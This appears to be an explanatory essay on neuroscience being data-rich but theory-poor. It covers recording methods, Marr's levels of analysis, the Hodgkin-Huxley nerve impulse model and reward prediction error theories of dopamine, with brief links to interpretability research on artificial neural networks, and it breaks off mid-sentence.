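# Neuroscience as a data-rich, theory-poor field, and what it suggests for interpretability

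## What does it mean to call neuroscience data-rich and theory-poor?

Neuroscience studies the cells in brains and nervous systems, the connections between those cells, and how their activity produces perception, memory and movement. Since the early 1990s, people in the field have described it as "data rich, but theory poor". They mean that neuroscientists have gathered an enormous number of facts about brains but have no general account of how brains work that ties them together. Neuroscience does have some good theories of limited scope. Whether the description is fair depends on what counts as a theory and, less obviously, on which data one has in mind.

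### Neurons, and how researchers get data from them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends signals down a fibre called the axon. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, and signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (Sejnowski and Churchland, 1993) gives an example in which an excitatory input raises it to −67 millivolts and an inhibitory input lowers it to −72. If enough excitation arrives close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, which is a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the axon. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input produces more or earlier spikes, but not bigger ones.

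Neurons meet at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at one usually triggers the release of a chemical, which shifts the voltage of the next cell. One neuron can affect a great many others this way. Roland (2023) writes in *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* that an axon can have 1,000 branches, so a single spike can become about 500 by the time it reaches the ends. Because dendrites also do a lot of processing that never leads to a spike, as Roland points out, a complete record of a brain's spikes would leave out part of what its neurons do.

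The classic recording tool is the electrode, a fine wire or fluid-filled glass needle that picks up the voltage in or near a cell. It times activity precisely, but for decades researchers could record only one neuron at a time. They usually summarise such recordings with a tuning curve, which plots a neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus or behaviour. For example, an experimenter might show an animal bars of light at different angles and count the spikes of a single cell in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes take in. The cell might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 10 times for a bar tilted by 30 degrees and hardly at all for a horizontal one. The curve is convenient, but Roland objects that averaging over repeats discards the moment-to-moment dynamics that a theory would have to explain.

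Other methods trade one kind of detail for another. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a fluorescent molecule that brightens when calcium enters the cell during a spike, and film the tissue through a microscope. They can watch thousands of cells at once, but the glow changes more slowly than the spikes and reflects them only indirectly. Electron microscopy shows individual synapses. Researchers cut a piece of brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice and trace every cell from one to the next. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, but the tissue is dead, so the map doesn't show activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common form of brain scanning, works on living people. It detects changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image combines signals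 from hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

Researchers also intervene by stimulating cells or making a lesion (an ablation), which means removing or silencing part of the system to see what changes. If the animal can no longer do something, the missing part was necessary for it. But this doesn't by itself show what the part contributed, just as losing a television's picture after cutting its power cable doesn't show what the cable does.

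Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon (2014) complained in *Putting big data to good use in neuroscience* that labs mostly use these techniques one at a time. One lab records spikes from a set of neurons without knowing their types or how they connect, while another reconstructs the wiring of the same circuit but has no recordings from it. A field can collect a lot of data this way and still rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same cells.

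### Data, models and theories

Data are measurements. A model is a particular set of equations, or a program, that represents a system. A theory, in the sense that matters when people call neuroscience theory-poor, is a small set of principles or equations that explains many findings and predicts new ones.

A very small model shows the difference. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, use this equation for a cell that receives no input and fires no spikes:

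τ dV/dt = −V + E

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E is its resting value and τ is a time constant. The voltage drifts back towards rest, more slowly as it gets closer. If a cell with a τ of 10 milliseconds is pushed from its resting value of −70 millivolts to −67, the 3-millivolt gap shrinks to about 1.1 millivolts after 10 milliseconds and to 0.4 after 20. The equation is the model. The theory behind it is that a neuron's electrical properties come from its semipermeable membrane, and that theory could be expressed in many other equations.

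Adding an input current, and a rule that the cell fires and resets whenever V reaches a threshold, gives the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its simplicity makes it useful, and it is a standard building block of network simulations. *Development of theoretical frameworks in neuroscience* (2022) gives it as an example of work done in the wrong order, with a simplified model becoming the foundation of theory and researchers designing their experiments to suit it. A field could have thousands of working models and still have little theory.

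Levenstein and colleagues define theory more loosely, as a set of ideas that can explain a set of phenomena. By that definition neuroscience has many theories. "Parkinson's disease is due to a loss of dopamine function in one part of the midbrain" would count as one. Roland requires more. He says a theory of a nervous system would explain how its elements interact at every scale, from molecules up. He thinks molecular biology does this at the molecular scale, but nothing does it for cells acting together. The review *Computational neuroscience* describes a third view, that a single framework like Newton's mechanics is the wrong thing to expect and a mosaic of partial theories is more plausible. If so, the lack of one grand theory is not a serious problem, though the field could still be missing many of the partial ones.

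Levenstein and colleagues also sort theories by the question they answer. A descriptive theory covers what happens, a mechanistic theory how it happens, and a normative theory why, in terms of a function or goal. Research on the visual cortex includes all three. Descriptive work established that many cells there respond best to a small striped patch with a certain position, angle and stripe width. A tuning curve by itself only describes this preference. Mechanistic models derive it from the way inputs converge from the thalamus, a relay between eye and cortex. Normative models show that such patches are a good way to represent a scene if, for example, the brain must keep the number of spikes low.

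### Marr's levels of analysis

David Marr, a mathematician and physiologist who worked on vision in the 1970s, drew a related distinction that neuroscientists still use. Using a cash register as his example, he argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires answering three questions: what problem it solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

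At the computational level, the cash register adds. It adds rather than multiplies because addition matches what people expect from shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, and one can work that out without opening the machine.

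The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. Suppose the prices are 37 and 25. In decimal notation, the register adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, for a total of 62. A binary machine solving the same problem would add 100101 and 011001 to get 111110, which is also 62, though its digits look nothing like the decimal ones.

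At the implementational level, toothed wheels, transistors, and a child with a pencil can all carry out the decimal procedure.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so complete knowledge of one can leave questions about the others unanswered. A parts list for the register and a recording of every wheel's movement would be excellent implementational data, but someone who already suspected that the machine adds would find addition in it far more easily. Most of the methods described above produce implementational data about brains.

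Brains are also harder to understand than tills because researchers aren't told what the goal is and have to hypothesise it. Levenstein and colleagues describe foraging rodents, which stay at reward sites longer than they should if they were maximising their reward. Researchers made the behaviour optimal again by assuming an extra hidden penalty. That kind of assumption could rescue almost any theory about goals, but it is credible here because later recordings and behavioural tests found something that works like the assumed penalty, akin to regret at leaving an option. Levenstein and colleagues also warn that neuroscientists have never agreed on which levels are relevant, or even on what makes something a level. Marr's three levels are best treated as questions to ask.

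### Where the phrase comes from

The complaint that neuroscience lacks theory is older than the phrase "data-rich and theory-poor". Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, turned to the brain in the late 1970s. In his 1979 article "Thinking about the Brain", he wrote that neuroscience lacked "a broad framework of ideas within which to interpret all the different approaches" (quoted in Kaplish 2016). He compared its condition to that of biochemistry and genetics before molecular biology.

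Crick wanted better data just as much as more theory, though people who want more theory like to cite him. The one-line summary of his article in Scientific American (1979) calls for new techniques as well as new ways of thinking. The article described three methods the field needed, as Siegel and Callaway (2004) recall in *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience*: a way to stain all the connections to a single neuron, a way to switch off all neurons of one type while sparing the rest, and a way to stain each area of the cortex differently so that anatomists could count and measure the areas. In a lecture at Stanford the following March, Crick (1980) asked what had made molecular biology move so fast, and put techniques ahead of ideas. He said towards the end that neurobiology was making solid progress on many fronts, but that the results did not yet fit together.

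The phrase appears in *The Computational Brain*, a 1992 book by the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Favela (2014), in *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, cites it to page 16. Aicardi (2014), in *Of the Helmholtz Club, South-Californian seedbed for visual and cognitive neuroscience*, counts Churchland, Sejnowski and Crick among the core members of a discussion group that met about once a month near Los Angeles from 1982. That doesn't prove Crick supplied the phrase, but researchers were clearly voicing the worry by then. The National Academy of Sciences' *Science at the Frontier* (1992) quotes Christof Koch, then working with Crick, as saying that biological data are necessary but, unfortunately, not sufficient for understanding the brain.

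Twenty-four years after their book, Churchland and Sejnowski (2016) called the slogan "half right" in *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience*. They still considered neuroscience "theory poor" because it had no integrated explanation of how people see, remember or swat a fly, and no account of schizophrenia or chronic depression that ran from molecules to behaviour. But they now thought the field also lacked data on networks of neurons. Fifty years of recording cells one at a time had been like looking at a scene through a soda straw, one random pixel at a time. Because networks connect single neurons to large brain systems, theories about that connection had too little data to constrain them.

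*Why Are Computational Neuroscience and Systems Biology So Separate?* (2008) describes modellers who connected their simulated neurons at random, generally because nobody knew the real connections. On this view, theory is poor partly because data are missing. The largest recordings have since grown from hundreds of neurons to hundreds of thousands, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether a lack of data or a lack of theory holds them back. Roland mostly blames a lack of concepts.

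### What would count as understanding a brain?

People who argue about whether neuroscience is theory-poor often have different achievements in mind. One is predicting what the neurons or the animal will do, given a stimulus or a situation. This can be done without knowing how the system works inside, just as someone with a pocket calculator can predict a cash register's totals exactly without knowing what is in the register.

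Another sense of "understanding" is knowing how to repair something. Levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, relieves the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Doctors can prescribe it successfully without knowing what computation the dopamine supports. This sense matters most to patients, and a field might do well by it while still lacking a good theory.

A third group wants to simulate the brain, as the European Union's Human Brain Project set out to do. In 1993 Sejnowski and Churchland estimated that a powerful workstation needed minutes to simulate one millisecond in the life of one neuron. Computers are far faster now, but speed was not the only difficulty. Roland notes that even relatively detailed models of the cortex go inactive without external input, whereas a living brain stays active awake or asleep. Levenstein and colleagues repeat an old joke that the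 best model of a cat is another cat, ideally the same one, and a perfect simulation of a brain might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

Finally, a researcher might state the algorithm, meaning what problem a part of the brain solves and by what steps, in terms that would also apply to another animal or a machine. This is closest to what Marr wanted, and most people who call neuroscience theory-poor seem to mean that it lacks something like this.

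Much of the disagreement over how neuroscience is doing comes from people applying different standards, which also imply different shortages. Anyone who wants to copy a brain neuron by neuron needs all the connections and their strengths, and will be short of data for a long time. Someone looking for an algorithm might already have enough data but lack the idea that would make sense of them.

### Artificial networks and their interpreters

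The same questions now come up for artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, by multiplying the activations of other units by adjustable numbers called weights, adding up the results and applying a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so nobody writes the procedure by hand and nobody automatically knows what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activity (a pattern across many units). They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Neuroscience is relevant to them because neuroscientists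 have spent much longer recording from, mapping and damaging large networks that no one designed by hand. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers with access to a network's files can read every weight and activation exactly. They hardly face the shortage of network data that Churchland and Sejnowski described in 2016, so it is especially useful for them to know what neuroscientists learned from their data with and without a theory.

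## How did Hodgkin and Huxley turn measurements into a theory of the nerve impulse?

Neuroscience has at least one theory that meets a strict definition, and it concerns the spike. In the late 1940s two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, measured the currents across the membrane of a squid's axon. They condensed the measurements into four equations and used them to calculate how a spike starts, what shape it takes and how fast it travels. They reported in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952) that the calculated spikes closely matched real ones.

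### Why the spike was hard to explain

A neuron's membrane separates two salt solutions, with much more potassium inside and much more sodium outside. Both are present as positively charged atoms, or ions. The German physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed in 1902 that a resting membrane lets only potassium through. Potassium then leaks out, taking positive charge with it, until the inside is negative enough to pull potassium back in as fast as it leaves. The voltage at which an ion's two flows balance is its equilibrium potential. Bernstein thought the membrane stops being selective during a spike, so the voltage collapses to about zero.

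At the peak of a real spike, the inside of the axon is positive by roughly 35 millivolts. Sodium was the obvious candidate to explain this because its equilibrium potential is positive. With concentrations of 450 millimoles per litre outside and 72 inside, that potential is 58 × log₁₀(450/72), or about 46 millivolts. When Hodgkin and Bernard Katz bathed squid axons in seawater with less sodium, the spikes shrank, and with no sodium they disappeared (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*).

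Testing this on a firing axon was difficult because voltage and current affect each other. A change in voltage alters how easily ions cross the membrane, and the current they carry changes the voltage again. In a spike this all happens within a few milliseconds, so a recording of the voltage can't separate sodium's contribution from potassium's.

### The voltage clamp

The squid *Loligo* has axons nearly half a millimetre across, hundreds of times thicker than most axons in a human brain. Hodgkin and Huxley could slide two thin wires more than a centimetre down inside one. The first wire measured the voltage. An amplifier compared that voltage with a value the experimenters had chosen and passed enough current through the second wire to cancel the difference. With this method, called the voltage clamp, if sodium ions flowed in, the amplifier drew off the same amount of charge, so its current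 measured the flow of ions. George Marmont had invented the clamp while working with the biophysicist Kenneth Cole, who showed Hodgkin his recordings in 1948. Brown credits Hodgkin and Huxley with adding the second wire, which removed a distortion in the larger currents, and above all with the analysis.

Holding the voltage fixed broke the loop. It also eliminated the current that charges the membrane, which flows only while the voltage is changing. The long wires kept the whole stretch of axon at one voltage, so no current flowed along its length. The only current left was the one that ions carried across the membrane, which Hodgkin and Huxley could plot against time at a known voltage.

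When Hodgkin and Huxley suddenly raised the voltage and held it there, current flowed inward for a millisecond or two, then reversed and stayed outward. They suspected that sodium carried the early current and potassium the late one. To separate the two, they repeated each step in seawater with 10% or 30% of the usual sodium. They assumed that this left the potassium current alone and shrank the sodium current by a constant factor, k, without changing its time course. Hardly any potassium current flows at the very start, so they could get k from the first part of the two records. For any later moment:

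sodium current = (I − I′) / (1 − k)

Here I is the total current in normal seawater and I′ is the total in low-sodium seawater. Suppose k is 0.25, I is 0.6 milliamps per square centimetre of membrane, flowing inward, and I′ is zero. The sodium current in normal seawater is then 0.6/0.75, or 0.8 inward, so the potassium current must be 0.2 outward. In low-sodium seawater, 0.2 of sodium current flows in and 0.2 of potassium current flows out, so anyone who saw only that record would think no current was flowing.

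Hodgkin and Huxley tested whether sodium carried the early current. If it did, the current should vanish when the clamp held the membrane at sodium's equilibrium potential, and cutting the sodium outside to a tenth should lower that voltage by a little under 60 millivolts. The shifts they measured were close to the calculated ones.

### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley then divided each current by the force driving it, which is the gap between the actual voltage and the ion's equilibrium potential. The result is the conductance, a measure of how easily that ion can cross. In modern notation, their main equation is:

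C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

The left side is the rate at which the membrane gains charge. The right side adds up the currents.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the squid axon |
|---|---|---|
| V | voltage inside relative to outside | −65 mV at rest |
| C | capacitance, the charge stored per unit of voltage | 1 µF/cm² |
| I | current from an electrode or from neighbouring membrane | depends on the experiment |
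| gNa, gK | greatest possible conductance to sodium and to potassium | 120 and 36 mS/cm² |
| gL | small fixed "leak" conductance to other ions | 0.3 mS/cm² |
| ENa, EK, EL | voltages at which each current is zero | +50, −77 and −54.4 mV |
| m, h, n | gating variables, which vary between 0 and 1 | 0.05, 0.60 and 0.32 at rest |

The other three equations govern the gating variables. The one for n is:

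dn/dt = αn (1 − n) − βn n

Hodgkin and Huxley pictured n as the fraction of certain charged particles in the membrane that are in the right position to let potassium pass. Particles move into position at the rate αn and out of it at the rate βn, and both rates depend only on the voltage. If potassium can cross only where four particles are in position at once, the chance that it can cross at a given place is n⁴. This explains why the recorded conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. When n rises from 0.1 to 0.5, n⁴ rises only from 0.0001 to about 0.06, but when n then halves, n⁴ falls to a sixteenth of its value.

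The equations for m and h have the same form. Sodium can pass only when three m particles are in position and the h particle isn't blocking the way. Raising the voltage increases m and n and reduces h, but at different speeds. With the axon clamped at 0 millivolts and 6 degrees, m covers nearly two-thirds of the distance to its new value in about a quarter of a millisecond. To cover the same fraction, h takes about 1 millisecond and n about 1.6.

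To find the rates, Hodgkin and Huxley fitted curves to clamp records at about a dozen voltages and looked for simple functions that matched the results. The particles were a guess. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay in the potassium conductance better than a fourth, but Hodgkin and Huxley didn't think the improvement justified the extra complication.

At rest, the inward and outward currents cancel. The potassium conductance is 36 × 0.32⁴, or about 0.37, and a driving force of 12 millivolts produces an outward current of 4.4 microamps per square centimetre. Sodium's conductance is only 1/35 of potassium's, but its driving force is 115 millivolts, so 1.2 microamps flow inward. The leak current supplies the remaining 3.2 microamps of inward current.

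### One spike, phase by phase

Suppose a shock raises the voltage from −65 to −50 millivolts. The variable m responds first, rising toward 0.25 while h and n barely change. With those values, the equation gives a sodium current of about 113 microamps inward, against 11 outward for potassium and the leak together. The difference raises the voltage at about 100 millivolts per millisecond, which increases m and so lets in more sodium, producing the rising phase of the impulse. After a much weaker shock, the outward currents exceed the inward one and the voltage falls back to rest, which is why the neuron has a threshold.

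As the voltage nears +50, the force on sodium shrinks. By then h is falling, which shuts off the sodium current, and n is rising, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops. Because n is slow to recover, the voltage falls past its resting value towards −77 and stays low for several milliseconds. During that time the axon is hard to excite again, since h is still small and potassium still leaves easily. In the calculations, as Brown describes them, a second strong shock 5 milliseconds after the first produced no spike, and a shock at 6 milliseconds produced a small spike.

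### Predicting a spike from clamped axons

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from axons whose voltage was clamped, which prevents spikes. They then tested whether the same equations would produce a realistic spike when the voltage was free to change.

A spike travels because current spreads along the inside of the axon and brings the next stretch of membrane to threshold. In the equation, I becomes (a/2R) ∂²V/∂x², where a is the axon's radius, R the electrical resistivity of its contents and x the distance along it. A travelling spike keeps its shape, so Hodgkin and Huxley could replace distance with time multiplied by speed, but they didn't know the speed. They guessed a value and worked through the equations in small steps. The calculated voltage ran off towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other direction if it was too high. Only one speed brought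 the voltage back to rest. Cambridge's computer was out of action for six months, so Huxley did the arithmetic on a hand-cranked calculator, taking three weeks over the travelling spike.

Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that the impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, about 11% slower than the 21.2 measured in the fibre whose radius and resistivity they had used. The calculated spike had roughly the right height, shape and duration. For an axon with the same voltage all along it, the calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts above rest, against a measured 8. The equations also reproduced an effect in which an axon fires when the experimenter switches off a current that had been making it more negative. Holding the voltage down raises h and lowers n, so for a moment after the current stops, sodium enters more easily than usual and potassium leaves less easily. Hodgkin and Huxley stressed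 that they had adjusted nothing to get these results. They added that adjusting the equations would have been very hard, because they usually couldn't tell in advance what a change would do.

The calculated peaks were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the missing delay in the potassium conductance. The calculated exchange of potassium in each spike was too large, and they had no good explanation for that. The comparison of speeds also rests on one fibre. But the equations approximately reproduced many features of a different kind of experiment, which a summary of the clamp data would not have done.

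### From the squid to other cells, and to ion channels

The constants in the table describe one axon of one animal, so the equations with those numbers are a model. The theory is the general idea that a spike comes from several conductances, each selective for certain ions and each with its own dependence on voltage and time. To model a different cell, researchers add or change terms. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens added a second potassium current, which switches off much as the sodium current does, to describe neurons in gastropods (snails and slugs). With this current, a neuron can fire slowly just above its threshold instead of jumping to a high rate, as Levy explains in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*. Other models include calcium currents.

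The physical gates were identified later. The 1952 papers do not mention ion channels, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille's recollection that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied no mechanism. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that channels exist, and Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. A single sodium channel opens and closes abruptly and at random, but when Neher and Fred Sigworth added up several hundred single-channel recordings in 1980, they got a smooth current like that of a whole cell.

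The potassium channel turned out to have four subunits, which matches the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, but the subunits don't cross from one side of the membrane to the other as the two had imagined. Craver calls such matches fortuitous, and the remark about fifth and sixth powers suggests he is right.

### Do the equations explain the spike or only describe it?

Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues that the equations on their own only describe the nerve impulse. Ptolemy's system of circles predicted where the planets would appear without showing why they move, and Craver thinks the variables m, h and n are similar, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose them to fit the measured curves. *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* also argues that using laws of physics such as Ohm's law doesn't by itself make the model an explanation.

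Both sides can quote the 1952 paper on whether the model explains the nerve impulse or only describes it. Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take their equations as more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability", and said that very different equations would probably have worked as well. In the next paragraph, they called permeability changes of this kind "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had reproduced. In *Potential Controversies*, Pence (2017) argues that Craver and others misread Hodgkin and Huxley, and that the model is causal.

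Levy separates the question of how a change in voltage opens a gate, which the equations don't answer, from the question of how a large number of gates together make a whole cell fire. Answering the second question requires assuming only that each gate is either open or shut and acts independently of the rest. Leaving out the gate's structure is then a sensible abstraction, like leaving out the anatomy of individual animals when modelling a population. Recordings from single channels confirmed this picture without relying on studies of channel structure.

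Levy's account seems right about the spike. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, said that the formulas for the conductances could be replaced with lookup tables. The tables would not explain why the conductances change, but the main equation would still show why a spike needs sodium outside the cell and why it has a threshold. Craver is right about the gates. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, stops spikes by blocking sodium channels. A modeller can reproduce this effect by setting the sodium conductance to zero, but that doesn't explain how the poison works. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Craver accepts that the equations explain a considerable amount when combined with what physiologists know about membranes and channels.

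### The limits of the theory, and what made it possible

In Marr's terms, this is a theory about implementation. It explains how a neuron fires but not what a network of neurons computes. Equations of the same form describe neurons involved in seeing and in breathing, so even a simulation of millions of them would need some further idea to explain what they do together. Researchers also cannot infer the constants from a circuit's behaviour, because different sets of conductances can produce the same rhythm. The theory treats the impulse as purely electrical, and *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* questions whether this account is complete. Hodgkin and Huxley limited their equations to the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon, which slowly runs down. The equations include no process that restores the sodium and potassium it exchanges.

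Hodgkin and Huxley had several advantages that are rare in neuroscience. The squid has an axon wide enough to insert wires into. The voltage clamp let them fix the membrane voltage, the variable that linked all the others, and low-sodium seawater let them change the sodium current while barely affecting the potassium current. They also had a good idea of what to look for. Chemists had already worked out how concentrations set an ion's equilibrium potential. Huxley had been calculating spikes from assumed sodium and potassium currents since 1947, before the pair had clamped an axon, and those calculations helped them plan the experiments.

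Hodgkin and Huxley therefore needed very little data. Brown finds 41 numbered axons in the papers, most of them from the summer of 1949, and works out that only 19 contributed to the published results. The description of how the sodium current shuts off came from two of those. A thousand more recordings of freely firing axons would have added little, because every one would have mixed the sodium and potassium currents together. Researchers who study a circuit in the cortex can now record from thousands of neurons, but they seldom know which variable to hold constant.

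## How did reward prediction error explain dopamine recordings, and does the explanation still hold?

Hodgkin and Huxley derived their equations from their own measurements. With dopamine, physiologists had recordings that were hard to explain, and computer scientists had an equation for machines that learn to predict. In the mid-1990s a few researchers noticed that the two matched and proposed that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. This became one of neuroscience's best-known theories of what a group of neurons computes. It still explains a lot, but there has been a serious competing theory since 2022.

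### What Schultz recorded

Most of the dopamine neurons discussed here lie in two small areas of the midbrain. Their axons spread widely, mainly to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Wolfram Schultz, a physiologist at the University of Fribourg, recorded from these neurons one at a time in awake monkeys and found that their firing was not mainly tied to movement. This was surprising because people who lose these neurons develop Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement.

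In an experiment Schultz and Ranulfo Romo published in 1990, monkeys reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple. More than 80% of the neurons fired a burst when the monkey touched the apple, as Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) recount in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*. The neurons did not respond to the reach or to the bare wire that held the apple on other trials. But when the box's door regularly opened to signal food, 77% of them fired at the door opening and did not respond to the food.

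In a later task, the monkey had to press a lever when a light came on, and it got a drop of juice half a second after the press. Early in training the neurons fired at the juice. After several days they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment when the juice should have come. There was no stimulus at that moment, so the decrease in firing must have depended on a prediction of when the juice was due. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons showed each of these responses.

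### Temporal-difference learning

The equation came from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference (TD) learning in the 1980s. A learner gives each situation a value, V, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. At every step it compares what it now expects with what it expected a moment ago:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The learner then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, α, called the learning rate:

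new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

The learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome before it learns, because a change in its own expectations is already informative.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and one unit of juice follows after a pause. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the light and the pause start with values of zero. The time before the light keeps a value of zero because the learner can't tell when the light will come. On trial 1 the only error comes with the juice, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and it raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On trial 2, going from the light into the pause produces an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the light's value to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the pause's value to 0.75. On trial 3 there is an error when the light comes on, 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, for the first time.

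| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, no juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

If a positive error corresponds to a burst of spikes and a negative error to a dip in firing, the table reproduces all three of Schultz's findings. The neurons fire a burst at the unexpected juice on trial 1 and at the light by trial 10, and they fire less than usual when the juice doesn't come on trial 11.

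In one version of the lever task, an instruction light showed which lever to press, and a second light exactly one second later signaled the monkey to go. The neurons did not respond to the second light, but they did when the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The equation also explains this result, because the second light changed the monkey's expectations only when its timing was unpredictable.

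### Why the match counted as a unification

Psychologists had already concluded that surprise drives learning. If a rat knows that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, an effect called blocking. The light already predicts the food, so δ is zero when the food arrives and no values change. One equation therefore described both the behaviour of rats and the spikes of monkeys' neurons. A program that used the equation had also learned to play backgammon at world-class level. In Marr's terms, the theory includes a problem (predicting reward), a procedure for solving it and a physical component that helps carry out the procedure.

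The fit is more impressive because nobody had devised the equation to fit dopamine neurons. Still, it took a while to persuade people, and Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the 1996 paper had been rejected seven times.

Schultz and colleagues also predicted results that nobody had yet obtained. If two cues in a row lead to reward, the burst should move to the earlier one. If the experimenter then leaves out the second cue, the neurons should dip when it was due, even though no reward is due yet. The model also had to explain the effects of changes in timing. When Schultz's laboratory delivered an expected reward half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. They dipped at the usual time if the reward was late but not if it was early.

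This last detail is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. In the worked example, a learner that received juice early would still be in the pause and expecting juice, so a dip should follow. Modellers can avoid this prediction by assuming that the animal takes the early juice to mean its wait is over, which is sensible but isn't in the equation. TD learning needs a list of the situations, or states, that an animal distinguishes, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over time. Much of the later dispute is about these states.

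### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Optogenetics can show that an animal learns from the signal, which recordings can't. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with a laser. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used blocking to test this. They taught rats that one cue predicted sugar, added a second cue, and activated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived. The first cue already predicted the sugar, so there would normally be no error, but the stimulation should create one. These rats learned about the second cue, while rats stimulated at other times did not. In 2016 another group found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons could imitate a negative error.

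These results show that dopamine can drive learning, but they don't show what the animal learns. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. On the simple TD account, the stimulation should add value to whatever came before it. Instead, it helped the rats learn that one event led to another, even when neither was a reward, and it did not make the cues valuable in themselves.

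### A range of predictions instead of an average

The 1997 model has one prediction and one error, and the dopamine neurons broadcast the error to the rest of the brain. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind, working with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, proposed that different dopamine neurons use different predictions. They took the idea from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the range of likely rewards, not just the average.

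Suppose a reward is 2 or 10 units with equal probability. If a neuron weights positive and negative errors equally, its prediction V settles at 6. If it weights positive errors three times as heavily, V settles where 3 × (10 − V) equals V − 2, which is 8. If it weights negative errors three times as heavily, V settles at 4. A reward of 5 then produces a negative error in the first two neurons and a positive error in the third. Together, the three predictions carry information about the spread of the rewards that a single average would lose.

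Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that had received seven different amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The neurons did differ in the amount at which they switched from a dip to a burst. The 1997 model would have treated these differences as noise, but neurons with high switching points responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the distributional theory requires. The researchers could also roughly reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same pairing of high predictions with stronger responses to positive errors in single neurons of a monkey's anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain.

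### Ramps, movements and neutral cues

Other differences are harder to explain. As rats and mice approach a reward, dopamine in the striatum sometimes climbs steadily. Once an animal has learned the route, nothing on the way should surprise it, so the climb looked more like value than like an error in value. In 2020 HyungGoo Kim and colleagues separated the two by teleporting mice forward in a virtual corridor. A jump towards the reward should raise value and keep it raised, but produce only a brief error. Kim's group saw brief bursts, as expected of an error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* counts this among the key results in favour of the TD account. An error can ramp if the animal's estimate of value climbs steeply enough as the goal gets closer. Still, mice show ramps only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trials themselves, which the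 equation alone does not predict.

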